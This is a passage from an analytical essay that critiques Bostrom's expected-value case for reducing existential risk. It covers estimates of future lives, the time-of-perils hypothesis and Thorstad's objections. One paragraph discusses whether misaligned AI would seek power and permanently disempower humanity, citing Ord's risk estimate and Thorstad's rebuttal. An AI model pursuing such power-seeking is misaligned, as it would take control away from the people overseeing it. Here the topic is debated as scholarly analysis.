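3. He gives a "luminosity ratio of stars" of about 100. The phrase is terse, but his result follows if it means one Sun-like star for every hundred solar masses of matter. That leaves 3 × 10¹⁹ stars.
4. One star in a thousand has a habitable planet, which makes 3 × 10¹⁶ planets.
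5. Each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, just like Earth in the smallest estimate. The total is 3 × 10³⁴ years of life.

So the inputs do yield his figure, which is equivalent to 10³² lives of a century each.

Bostrom admits that the last three inputs are debatable, but says that changing them by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would make little difference to the astronomical size of the total. He is right about those inputs. If only one star in a million had a habitable planet, there would still be room for 10²⁹ lives, ten trillion times as many as on Earth alone. The distance people can travel matters more than it may seem to, because the volume they can reach grows with its cube. Travellers going half as fast would reach roughly an eighth of the volume. The assumption that people can settle other galaxies at all matters far more, because the estimate doesn't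 apply if they can't.

### Minds in computers

The largest of the three estimates assumes that most future minds will run on computers instead of in biological brains. Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ "subjective life-years" for emulated human brains, meaning years as the emulated person experiences them. An emulation running at ten times normal speed would experience ten such years per calendar year but need ten times the computing power, so speed doesn't change the total.

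Bostrom starts from the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second, given efficient computers built with advanced nanotechnology. He assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so one star could run 10²⁵ emulations at once. Over a star's average lifetime, which he takes to be 5 billion years, they would live a total of 5 × 10³⁴ years. A single star would therefore support more human experience than all the inhabited planets in the previous estimate combined. Multiplying by the same 3 × 10¹⁹ stars gives 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ life-years, which again agrees with his figure, or about 10⁵² lives of a century each.

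Both the journal and web versions of the paper equate 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ basic computational operations, but these figures do not agree. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, and 10⁵⁴ life-years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸. Bostrom's figure of 10⁷¹ is exactly 10⁵⁴ × 10¹⁷, which suggests that he left out the number of seconds in a year. The discrepancy does not affect the number of lives, because the lifetime of a star is already in years.

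Nearly all the gap between the biological and emulation estimates comes from how many minds each star supports. The biological estimate averages a million people per star, since only one star in a thousand has any, while the emulation estimate averages 10²⁵ minds per star. The comparison therefore depends on whether emulations would have conscious lives that count as much as biological ones. If they were like the unconscious machines in Bostrom's example of flawed realization, the 10⁵⁴ life-years would contain no experience.

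Bostrom also mentions that a civilization close to the limits of known physics could support far more life. If it saved all the mass and energy within reach until the universe stopped cooling, it could carry out up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations. If each counts as one brain operation, that would be enough for about 3 × 10⁹⁶ life-years. He does not use this figure in his argument and regards it as less conservative, since it relies on technology that nobody has yet imagined.

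### The two headline results

Bostrom then multiplies the number of lives by a small reduction in the probability of losing them. He begins with the Earth-only estimate and reduces existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point". A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The calculation is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

This is a hundred million lives, and Bostrom correctly describes it as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

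Most of that value comes from counting people who do not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will be alive over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who, on one estimate, could ever be born. The same 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would be worth more than 6 billion lives if everyone counted and 800 if only the next ten generations did. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today, it would be worth about 80 lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

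His other result uses the 10⁵² emulated lives. Bostrom allows the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives, and ignores whatever the future might hold in the other 99 per cent of cases. He then considers a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The calculation is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

But Bostrom says that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. This value is too small by a factor of ten billion.

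The error appears in both the journal article and the web version, and Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), a paper on decision theory, quotes the same wording. The journalist Dylan Matthews repeated the error in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). One reader noticed the discrepancy and asked about it in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Someone replied that the reader's answer of 10³⁰ looked correct, but the reader was still not quite convinced, thinking that such an obvious mistake should already have been caught.

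Correcting the figure strengthens Bostrom's case, since his original number was too low. The correction is a factor of ten billion, but it doesn't change his conclusion, because both numbers are far larger than the billion lives he was comparing them with. That margin makes the argument hard to overturn by disputing its inputs, but it also means the argument gives little guidance on which inputs are worth getting right. Tarsney takes the passage to favour an astronomical long-term payoff even when the chance of success is about 10⁻³⁰. Whether anyone should act on chances that small is a separate question from how much is at stake.

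### How small a reduction would be enough

Bostrom suggests, based on these results, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good that one could be certain of providing, such as saving a billion lives. He presents this stronger conclusion only as something that "one might consequently argue". The table below shows how large the reduction would have to be, on each estimate, to match the value of saving a billion lives.

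| Estimate | Lives at stake | Value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction | Reduction worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives | 10⁻⁷ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives | 10⁻²³ |
| Emulated minds, at 1 per cent credence | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴² lives | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Emulated minds | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives | 10⁻⁴³ |

The Earth-only estimate does not support the stronger conclusion. On that estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, a tenth of the billion it would have to exceed. For the comparison to hold for much smaller reductions, the estimate must include a future in space, but it need not include emulated minds. With 10³² biological lives at stake and the same 1 per cent credence, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would be worth ten billion lives.

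Bostrom also suggests that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, whether good or bad, is almost certainly larger in value than the direct benefit to the people saved. A billion extra people would affect politics, the economy and research. If 10⁵⁰ lives are at stake, a change in risk of only 10⁻⁴¹ would outweigh the lives saved, and it is hard to believe that so large an event would change the risk by less than that. But nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall. If the extra people made a catastrophe slightly more likely, then on this reasoning saving them would have done more harm than good. On the Earth-only estimate, the change would have to be at least 10⁻⁷, which makes Bostrom's "almost certainly" much less obvious.

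All these comparisons measure value in lives, which relies on Bostrom's assumption that value adds up. They also treat a new life as equal to a life saved. On the total view, this slightly undervalues future lives, because saving a fifty-year-old adds a few decades of life, while each future life in the estimates lasts about a century. But a factor of two or three hardly affects the comparisons.

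Rejecting the assumption that value adds up across people makes a much bigger difference. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use Bostrom's estimates to illustrate "arguments from astronomical scale", which infer that something is far more important because it affects far more individuals. They imagine ten billion people with a well-being of 1 each, and a choice between raising everyone to 2 and creating any number of new people with a well-being of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are enough of them, but on the average view it is always better to raise the people who already exist, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average to 2. Tarsney and Thomas also argue that extinction may matter greatly even on the average view, once one includes the many other beings who exist whatever humanity does.

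### Potential and expectation

A more basic difficulty is that Bostrom moves from how many lives could exist to the expected loss from an existential catastrophe. He first says that Earth has the potential for at least 10¹⁶ lives, and later that the expected loss is greater than the value of 10¹⁶ lives. This step needs a premise about what would happen if humanity avoided the catastrophe.

Suppose that several futures could follow. One would contain N₁ lives and has probability p₁, another would contain N₂ lives and has probability p₂, and so on. The expected loss is then

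p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

If humanity stays on Earth with a population of a billion, this sum reaches 10¹⁶ only if humanity is certain to last the full billion years. If it has a one in ten chance of lasting that long, and otherwise soon dies out from another cause, the expected loss is about 10¹⁵. Avoiding one catastrophe does not prevent later ones, and the larger those later risks are, the lower the estimate.

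A good reply on Bostrom's behalf is that larger futures belong in the sum too, and even a minute chance of one can make up the shortfall. A one in 10¹⁶ chance of 10³² lives across the universe adds 10¹⁶ lives to the expected total, so 10¹⁶ may well be too low as an expectation. But Bostrom recommends the figure because it "entirely ignores the possibility of space colonisation and software minds". A reader who accepts it for that reason, but defends it by citing a small chance of settling space, is no longer ignoring that possibility.

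The 1 per cent in the emulation result is only the probability that the estimate of what a technologically mature civilization could produce is correct. It does not include the chance that humanity, if it avoided a given catastrophe, would become such a civilization and then use its resources to create good lives. If that chance were one in a thousand, the result would fall from 10³⁰ lives to 10²⁷.

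Newberry sees the same problem in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which Bostrom raised his estimates to at least 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ lives with digital people included. Newberry points out that these are estimates of how many people could exist, not the expected number, which he tries to estimate instead.

Newberry expects at least a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) lives if humanity never leaves Earth. He multiplies a lifespan of a million years for humanity by 11 billion lives per century, the population that the United Nations projects for 2100. Humanity might last that long if it faced only natural dangers. Human-made dangers could shorten its lifespan by at most a million years, while controlling the dangers could lengthen it by hundreds of millions. A one in a thousand chance of surviving for a billion years is enough to give an expected lifespan of a million. Newberry therefore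 regards his figure as conservative.

This estimate of 10¹⁴ lives is about a hundredth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶, because it assumes a population eleven times larger but humanity surviving for only a thousandth as long. Under this estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about a million lives instead of a hundred million. That is still a large benefit for so small a reduction, but whether it would be good value depends on how much the reduction cost.

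The expected number of future lives grows quickly once space settlement is included. Newberry estimates that a settled Solar System would hold about 10²⁷ lives. He assumes that the Sun's output, roughly two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, could support two billion times as many people, and that this population would last for about 2.5 billion years. Even a one in a million chance of this future would mean 10²¹ expected lives. Across all the futures together, including those with digital people, his estimate is about 10³⁰. He calls this estimate more speculative because it depends on simplifying assumptions and on how likely one thinks each future is.

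If 10³⁰ is right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth ten billion lives in expectation. That is a tiny fraction of the value Bostrom gave it, even with his slip uncorrected, but still ten times the billion lives he compared it with. For people who are extremely pessimistic about the larger futures, Newberry puts the expectation nearer 10²⁸. The same reduction would then be worth only a hundred million lives, less than saving a billion people.

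## Estimating the risk and what reducing it is worth

Bostrom multiplies the number of lives at stake by an assumed reduction in risk. The value of an actual precaution depends on the current risk, how much of it the precaution removes, and the risk in later centuries. The later risk can change the result the most, but Bostrom gives no figure for it.

### Estimates for this century

Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. He adds that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. As with the lion in the cave, people can form an estimate without a record of past cases. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on risk assessment, makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle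 Challenger. They had no large statistical trials to rely on, but someone still had to choose among options that included doing nothing.

Bostrom supports his range with two figures, and neither is strong evidence. One comes from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, reported in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The median best guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most experts, and Bostrom warns that their views may not be representative. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) gives the figure more authority than it deserves by attributing an estimate of "nearly 1 in 5" to the Future of Humanity Institute.

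The other figure comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. It used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year to work out how heavily to discount the future. Over a century, this compounds to about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, describes the 0.1 per cent as an upper-bound modelling assumption. If so, it reflects what economists were willing to assume and is hardly evidence of how likely extinction is.

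Other estimates cover different events and periods, as the table below shows. The philosopher John Leslie's figure comes from *Global catastrophic risk*, an archived encyclopedia entry. Spread evenly over the period it covers, his figure amounts to about 7 per cent a century, although the entry gives 9.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
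| Martin Rees, astronomer, 2003 | Collapse of civilization | To 2100 | 50% |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Human extinction | One century | 9.5% (assumed) |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About a century | 1 in 6 |

Rees's figure is the highest, but it is for a collapse, from which civilization might recover. Ord's figure is lower than the survey's even though it covers stagnation and lasting tyranny as well as extinction. Ord asks readers to take his numbers only as showing the right order of magnitude.

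### Why Bostrom blames technology

Bostrom thinks the great bulk of existential risk comes from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. If these dangers had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. At one in 10,000, Ord's estimate for natural risk over the next century, it would have been about 82 per cent. Bostrom notes that this record may make the past look safer than it was, because nobody would be here to look back if humanity had died out. But studies of particular hazards also suggest that natural extinction within a century or so is extremely unlikely.

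No comparable record exists for new technology. Bostrom names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as likely sources of risk, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A "black ball" would be a technology that is easy to make, does enormous damage and has no feasible defence. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had not required rare and expensive fissile material. The comparison explains why past luck is little comfort, but it gives no way to estimate how many black balls there are, so any figure for the risk must come from arguments about particular technologies.

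Some of those arguments are open to doubt. Ord puts the existential risk from artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with human ones at about one in ten, more than half of his total. A common argument for worrying about such systems is that they would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it so far that it permanently disempowers humanity. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. He adds that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act, but Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself show that AI would permanently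 disempower humanity. Without the risk from AI, Ord's total would fall to about 7 per cent.

### When a calculation of safety may be wrong

Very low estimates raise a different problem. Bostrom takes it from *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If A means that the analysis is sound, the overall probability is

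P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster given A) + P(not A) × P(disaster given not A).

Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. There is a 10⁻³ chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and if it is, the risk is 10⁻³. The overall risk is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the calculation until it gave 10⁻¹² would barely change the total. A second, independent argument for safety would lower it more, because both arguments would have to fail.

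Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Some people feared that this particle accelerator might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the physics behind that number is right, no one should be that confident in a chain of human reasoning.

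However, the formula does not imply that every supposedly safe experiment is dangerous. Finding a mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe does not show that the bridge is likely to fall. If the risk after an error were 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻³, the total in the example would be only 1 per cent above the stated risk. Bostrom says only that the risk after an error "may be fairly high".

The possibility of error also does little to raise estimates that are already substantial. If an analysis puts the risk at 20 per cent and has a one in ten chance of being badly flawed, the overall risk must lie between 18 and 28 per cent, whatever the risk would be if the analysis were flawed.

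### What a reduction is worth if the risk stays constant

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high existential risk often makes precautions less valuable, contrary to what one might expect. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument the total view, the use of expected value and an existential risk of 20 per cent per century, then asks what lowering that risk would be worth.

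He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century. Both stay the same for ever, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of also surviving the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

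The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gains the value of this century and then has the same prospects that it had at the start. These are worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. The value of the precaution is

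fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk but the future it protects is shorter by the same factor. Even eliminating the risk for this century (f = 1) would gain only the value of one century.

Bostrom states his reduction in percentage points, so it is an absolute cut of 10⁻⁸ and not a fraction of the existing risk. An absolute cut is worth its size multiplied by v/r. In his Earth-only estimate, a billion people live for about a century each, which makes v equal to 10⁹ lives. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, the cut is worth

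10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives.

Bostrom's estimate was a hundred million lives. The same reduction in risk would save an average of 80 of the eight billion people now alive, so on these inputs the whole future is worth less than the present generation.

### Risk in one century and risk over all of them

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, explains how the same reduction can lead to two such different answers. *Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One mistake is to measure cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long time, when people can mostly affect only the risk in their own period. A constant risk of r per century adds up to a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ over N centuries.

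The billion years Bostrom assumes contain ten million centuries. A 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk would save a hundred million lives only if it raised the chance of surviving all those centuries by 10⁻⁸. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, that chance is practically zero. Raising it to 10⁻⁸ would require a risk of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly too low). People would have to cut the risk by a factor of about a hundred thousand and keep it that low for a billion years.

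Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's statement is not strictly false. Bostrom's abstract refers to "net existential risk", which may well mean the total over all time. If so, the multiplication is correct, but reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be an immense achievement rather than a tiny one.

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the existential risk that remains after a given precaution. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagine spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assume ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If biological extinction has a 2 per cent chance per century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

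Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20 per cent per century. Most of those future years would then never happen, because something else would kill everyone first, and the cost rises to about $50 per year of life. If the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is about $250. His benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100. At $250, the biosecurity programme would no longer be better value than buying bed nets against malaria, but it would still be worth its price, since governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

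Lowering the risk in every century would help less than one might hope. On the constant-risk model, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries, which is a lot but far less than ten million.

### Growing and shrinking populations

The constant-risk model also assumes that every century is equally valuable. Among the kinds of growth Thorstad considers in *High risk, low reward* is one in which settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, so the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 present centuries if the risk were 20 per cent, and 75 billion if it were 0.02 per cent. The first figure is much smaller because high risk leaves little time for growth. Even travelling close to the speed of light,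 settlers would need more than 500 centuries to reach the far side of the galaxy, and at 20 per cent risk per century, humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 10⁻⁴⁸.

A sudden jump in value would avoid this problem. Suppose that after five centuries people or digital minds fill the Solar System, with 10¹⁹ lives per century, roughly the population assumed in Newberry's estimate. Cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ today would then be worth about 160 billion lives, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century for ever. The civilization would survive only a few centuries on average, but each century would contain ten billion times as many lives as one in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate.

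A permanently high risk therefore defeats the Earth-only calculation but not every argument from a large future. A defender can drop the Earth-only estimate, but the case then depends on reaching an enormous population soon.

Thorstad's third correction gives a reason to doubt this. He distinguishes how many people a place could support from how many will live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, below the level needed to replace each generation. Under that projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Cutting the risk of losing all of them by 10⁻⁸ would be worth at most 300 lives.

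The projection assumes that current trends continue, and Thorstad acknowledges that they may not. For example, groups with high fertility might become a larger share of the population, or new technology might make raising children easier. He replies that fertility is also falling in those groups and that washing machines did not reverse the decline. These are good reasons not to expect a large population, but the calculation requires only some chance of a large population. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a billion people will live on Earth for a billion years, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, more than 3,000 times the projection's upper figure.

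Even if humanity expands into space, the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how fast the population grows. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk does more good than ordinary aid if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad instead assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent. He grants that digital minds designed to value expansion might be far more likely than people to reach a large share of their maximum possible population.

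### The time of perils

Without a rapid expansion, Bostrom's result depends on risk falling in the future. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent this century and then drops to 10⁻⁷, one in ten million, in every later century. Surviving this century would be worth v divided by the later risk, or 10⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 10¹⁶ lives. A cut of 10⁻⁸ would then be worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

This is again Bostrom's figure of a hundred million. It slightly overstates the Earth-only case because the sum has no end date. If the planet becomes uninhabitable after a billion years, the figure is about 63 million.

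The idea that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there is the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. *High risk, low reward* shows that the dangerous period must be short as well as temporary. If it lasts N centuries, an absolute cut of d in this century's risk is worth approximately

d × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v ÷ (later risk per century),

plus a small amount for the dangerous centuries themselves. The factor in the middle is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table applies this to Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸, with a 20 per cent risk per century until the danger passes.

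| Length of the dangerous period | Lives gained if later risk is 1 in 1,000 per century | Lives gained if later risk is 1 in 10 million per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 5 centuries | 4,100 | 41 million |
| 10 centuries | 1,400 | 13 million |
| 50 centuries | 50 | 1,800 |
| For ever | 50 | 50 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, and the other only after a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year is out, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

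A short time of perils also makes high present risk once again a reason to act. If the danger lasts only this century, halving a 20 per cent risk protects ten times as much as halving a 2 per cent risk. If it lasts N centuries, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth most when the risk is about 1/N per century. Above that level, the cut is worth less because humanity is more likely to die out in one of the remaining dangerous centuries.

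Ord's estimates already imply a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by much lower risk. He gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Since he puts the risk for the coming century at one in six, the total risk across all later centuries can be at most 40 per cent if humanity survives this one. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of survival would drop below one half after only four centuries.

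### Bostrom's reasons for expecting later safety

Bostrom does not use the phrase "time of perils" in the 2013 paper, but he recognizes that he needs a similar idea. He writes that estimating the value of reducing other existential risks requires estimating the chance of subsequent ruination, which happens only after a civilization has matured in good condition. He suggests that this chance might be low, and perhaps "extremely low" if humanity gets the initial arrangement right.

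One of his reasons is that no disaster confined to a single planet could kill everyone once there were many self-sustaining colonies in space. If disasters strike colonies independently, and each of ten colonies faces a 20 per cent risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. But if one in a thousand of the disasters that destroy a colony would also destroy all the others, the overall risk could not fall below 0.02 per cent per century, which is about two thousand times higher.

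Thorstad expects the worst disasters to be of this shared kind. Colonies would offer good protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. It is harder to see how a colony on Mars could stop a hostile superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth, or a group determined to spread an engineered disease. Colonies many light years away might have time to prepare, but people will not settle that far away for millennia. The table above shows how much would be lost to such a delay. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) shares the worry that removing risks one at a time will not secure a long future without some "real game-changer".

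Bostrom also argues that a mature civilization would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, having drawn nearly all the balls from his urn. This would end the danger of being surprised by a discovery, but a civilization that knows how to make a terrible weapon could still make it. Humanity would also have to make the remaining discoveries before reaching that point. Thorstad points out that people who think risk is high because technology has become so powerful should expect more powerful technology to increase it, unless something else changes.

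Bostrom answers that better judgement would come with the technology. A mature civilization would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and act against many of them. This is probably his best reason, because better judgement could help against human-made dangers of every kind, and could do so long before anyone settled another star system. But he also lists machine superintelligence among the largest risks, so his argument relies on a development that is itself a major danger.

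*High risk, low reward* does not really test this possibility. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. He concentrates instead on hopes that humanity will grow wiser by more familiar means, and finds them weak. One such hope is that a unified world would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so unity would give their governments less than seven times as many people to protect. The risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that.

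Bostrom's remaining reason for thinking subsequent ruination less likely concerns coordination. A mature civilization that could not coordinate might be bound to degenerate, but he would classify that as flawed realization. If humanity has avoided flawed realization, it must therefore have solved the coordination problem. This makes subsequent ruination less likely partly by definition, because Bostrom counts uncoordinated civilizations under flawed realization instead. This classification doesn't make humanity more likely to reach a safe state.

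### An economic argument

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner describes another way society could become safer. In his 2020 model, society divides its workers and research between consumption, which raises existential risk, and safety, which lowers it. As people become richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe. A society that allocated its resources optimally would therefore move them towards safety, and under certain conditions the risk would rise for a time and then fall towards zero.

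Thorstad regards this argument as one of the best for a time of perils, but doubts two of its assumptions. The risks that worry people most come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety research can itself create risks. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could also direct them towards it. There is also little reason to expect an optimal allocation of resources when, as Bostrom also argues, existential safety is an undersupplied public good. The same problem is a reason to doubt that later generations will keep the risk low.

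A participant in the forum discussion of *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, but had not checked, that Aschenbrenner's conclusion comes mainly from the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the model is more useful for showing what would follow from effective safety research than for judging whether such research is possible.

### What a small credence does to the sum

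None of these arguments establishes a time of perils, but an expected-value calculation does not require certainty. Let q be the credence that the risk will fall to 10⁻⁷ after this century, and suppose that otherwise it will stay at 20 per cent for ever. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is then worth

q × 10⁸ + (1 − q) × 50 lives.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a lasting safe state is possible. Suppose also that, if it is possible and humanity avoids the present danger, there is a one in ten chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. Then q is 1 per cent, and the cut is worth about a million lives, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure but 20,000 times the figure for a permanently high risk. As with flawed safety analyses, almost all of the total comes from the possibility that the main model is wrong. To keep the value close to 50 lives, Thorstad would have to show that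 q is well below one in a million, which his objections to the arguments for a time of perils do not do.

However, the fall to 10⁻⁷ has to last. Each of millions of generations would have to resist saving money or gaining an advantage by taking a risk when almost all of the harm would fall on its successors. If the risk fell only to 1 per cent per century, the cut would be worth about a thousand lives, even if that fall were certain. It may therefore be reasonable to be much more confident in some improvement than in one as large and permanent as the calculation requires.

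Thorstad also thinks uncertainty about the model is a reason for caution. If earlier calculations left out three important considerations, there are probably others that nobody has noticed. Some could further lower the value of reducing the risk, and others could raise it. A small credence in the time of perils adds one large positive term to the calculation, but other terms may still be missing.

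The amount worth spending to reduce existential risk depends heavily on one's credence in the time of perils. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets can save a life for about $5,000. To compete with them, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's existential risk would have to cost less than $250,000 if the risk never falls. The limit rises to about $5 billion with a 1 per cent credence in the time of perils, and to about $500 billion with certainty. At a credence of one in a million, it would be about $750,000, with two-thirds of the value coming from a scenario judged almost certainly false.

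## Deciding whether tiny chances of vast value should guide action

Expected value calculations weight a one in a million chance in proportion to its probability, even when most of a project's worth depends on it. Many people who readily multiply probabilities by values in ordinary life stop trusting the method when the probability is tiny and the value vast. How much this distrust undermines Bostrom's argument depends on who is acting, because some uses of the argument don't involve tiny probabilities.

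### One percentage point and one part in a trillion

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that spending $100 billion would lower the risk of human extinction this century by one percentage point. That would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, four times as much. Tarsney warns against taking the estimate too seriously, but if it is roughly right, the case for spending the money doesn't depend on future people or on a tiny chance.

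A donor acting alone might lower existential risk by only 10⁻¹², or one part in a trillion. On average, her gift would save less than a hundredth of one life among people alive today, so it competes with a donation for bed nets only if future people count. It will almost certainly make no difference. Bostrom's second calculation is more extreme, using a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ and a 1 per cent credence that the future could hold 10⁵² lives.

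| Case | Cut in risk | Present lives saved on average | Lives gained, Earth-only estimate | Lives gained, 1 per cent credence in 10⁵² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 10⁻² | 80 million | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴⁸ |
| Lone donor | 10⁻¹² | 0.008 | 10,000 | 10³⁸ |
| Bostrom's second calculation | 10⁻²⁰ | Under a billionth | 0.0001 | 10³⁰ |

The result in the bottom row depends entirely on a credence of 1 per cent, which is not tiny. Without that credence, the reduction in risk would be worth a ten-thousandth of a life.

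The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry defends causes like the donor's by comparing them to voting. A voter may have a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, yet few people think that makes voting irrational. Ten billion gifts like the donor's would together lower the risk by a percentage point, so she can see hers as part of an effort with a fair chance of mattering. This is a good reply if such an effort exists or could exist. It is much weaker for a gift that cuts the risk by only 10⁻²⁰, because lowering the risk by a percentage point would then take 10¹⁸ contributions.

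Bostrom does not defend the bottom row, because his note on infinite values and extremely small chances leaves both problems open. He knew both well, and had published a short dialogue about extremely small chances four years earlier.

### Pascal's mugging

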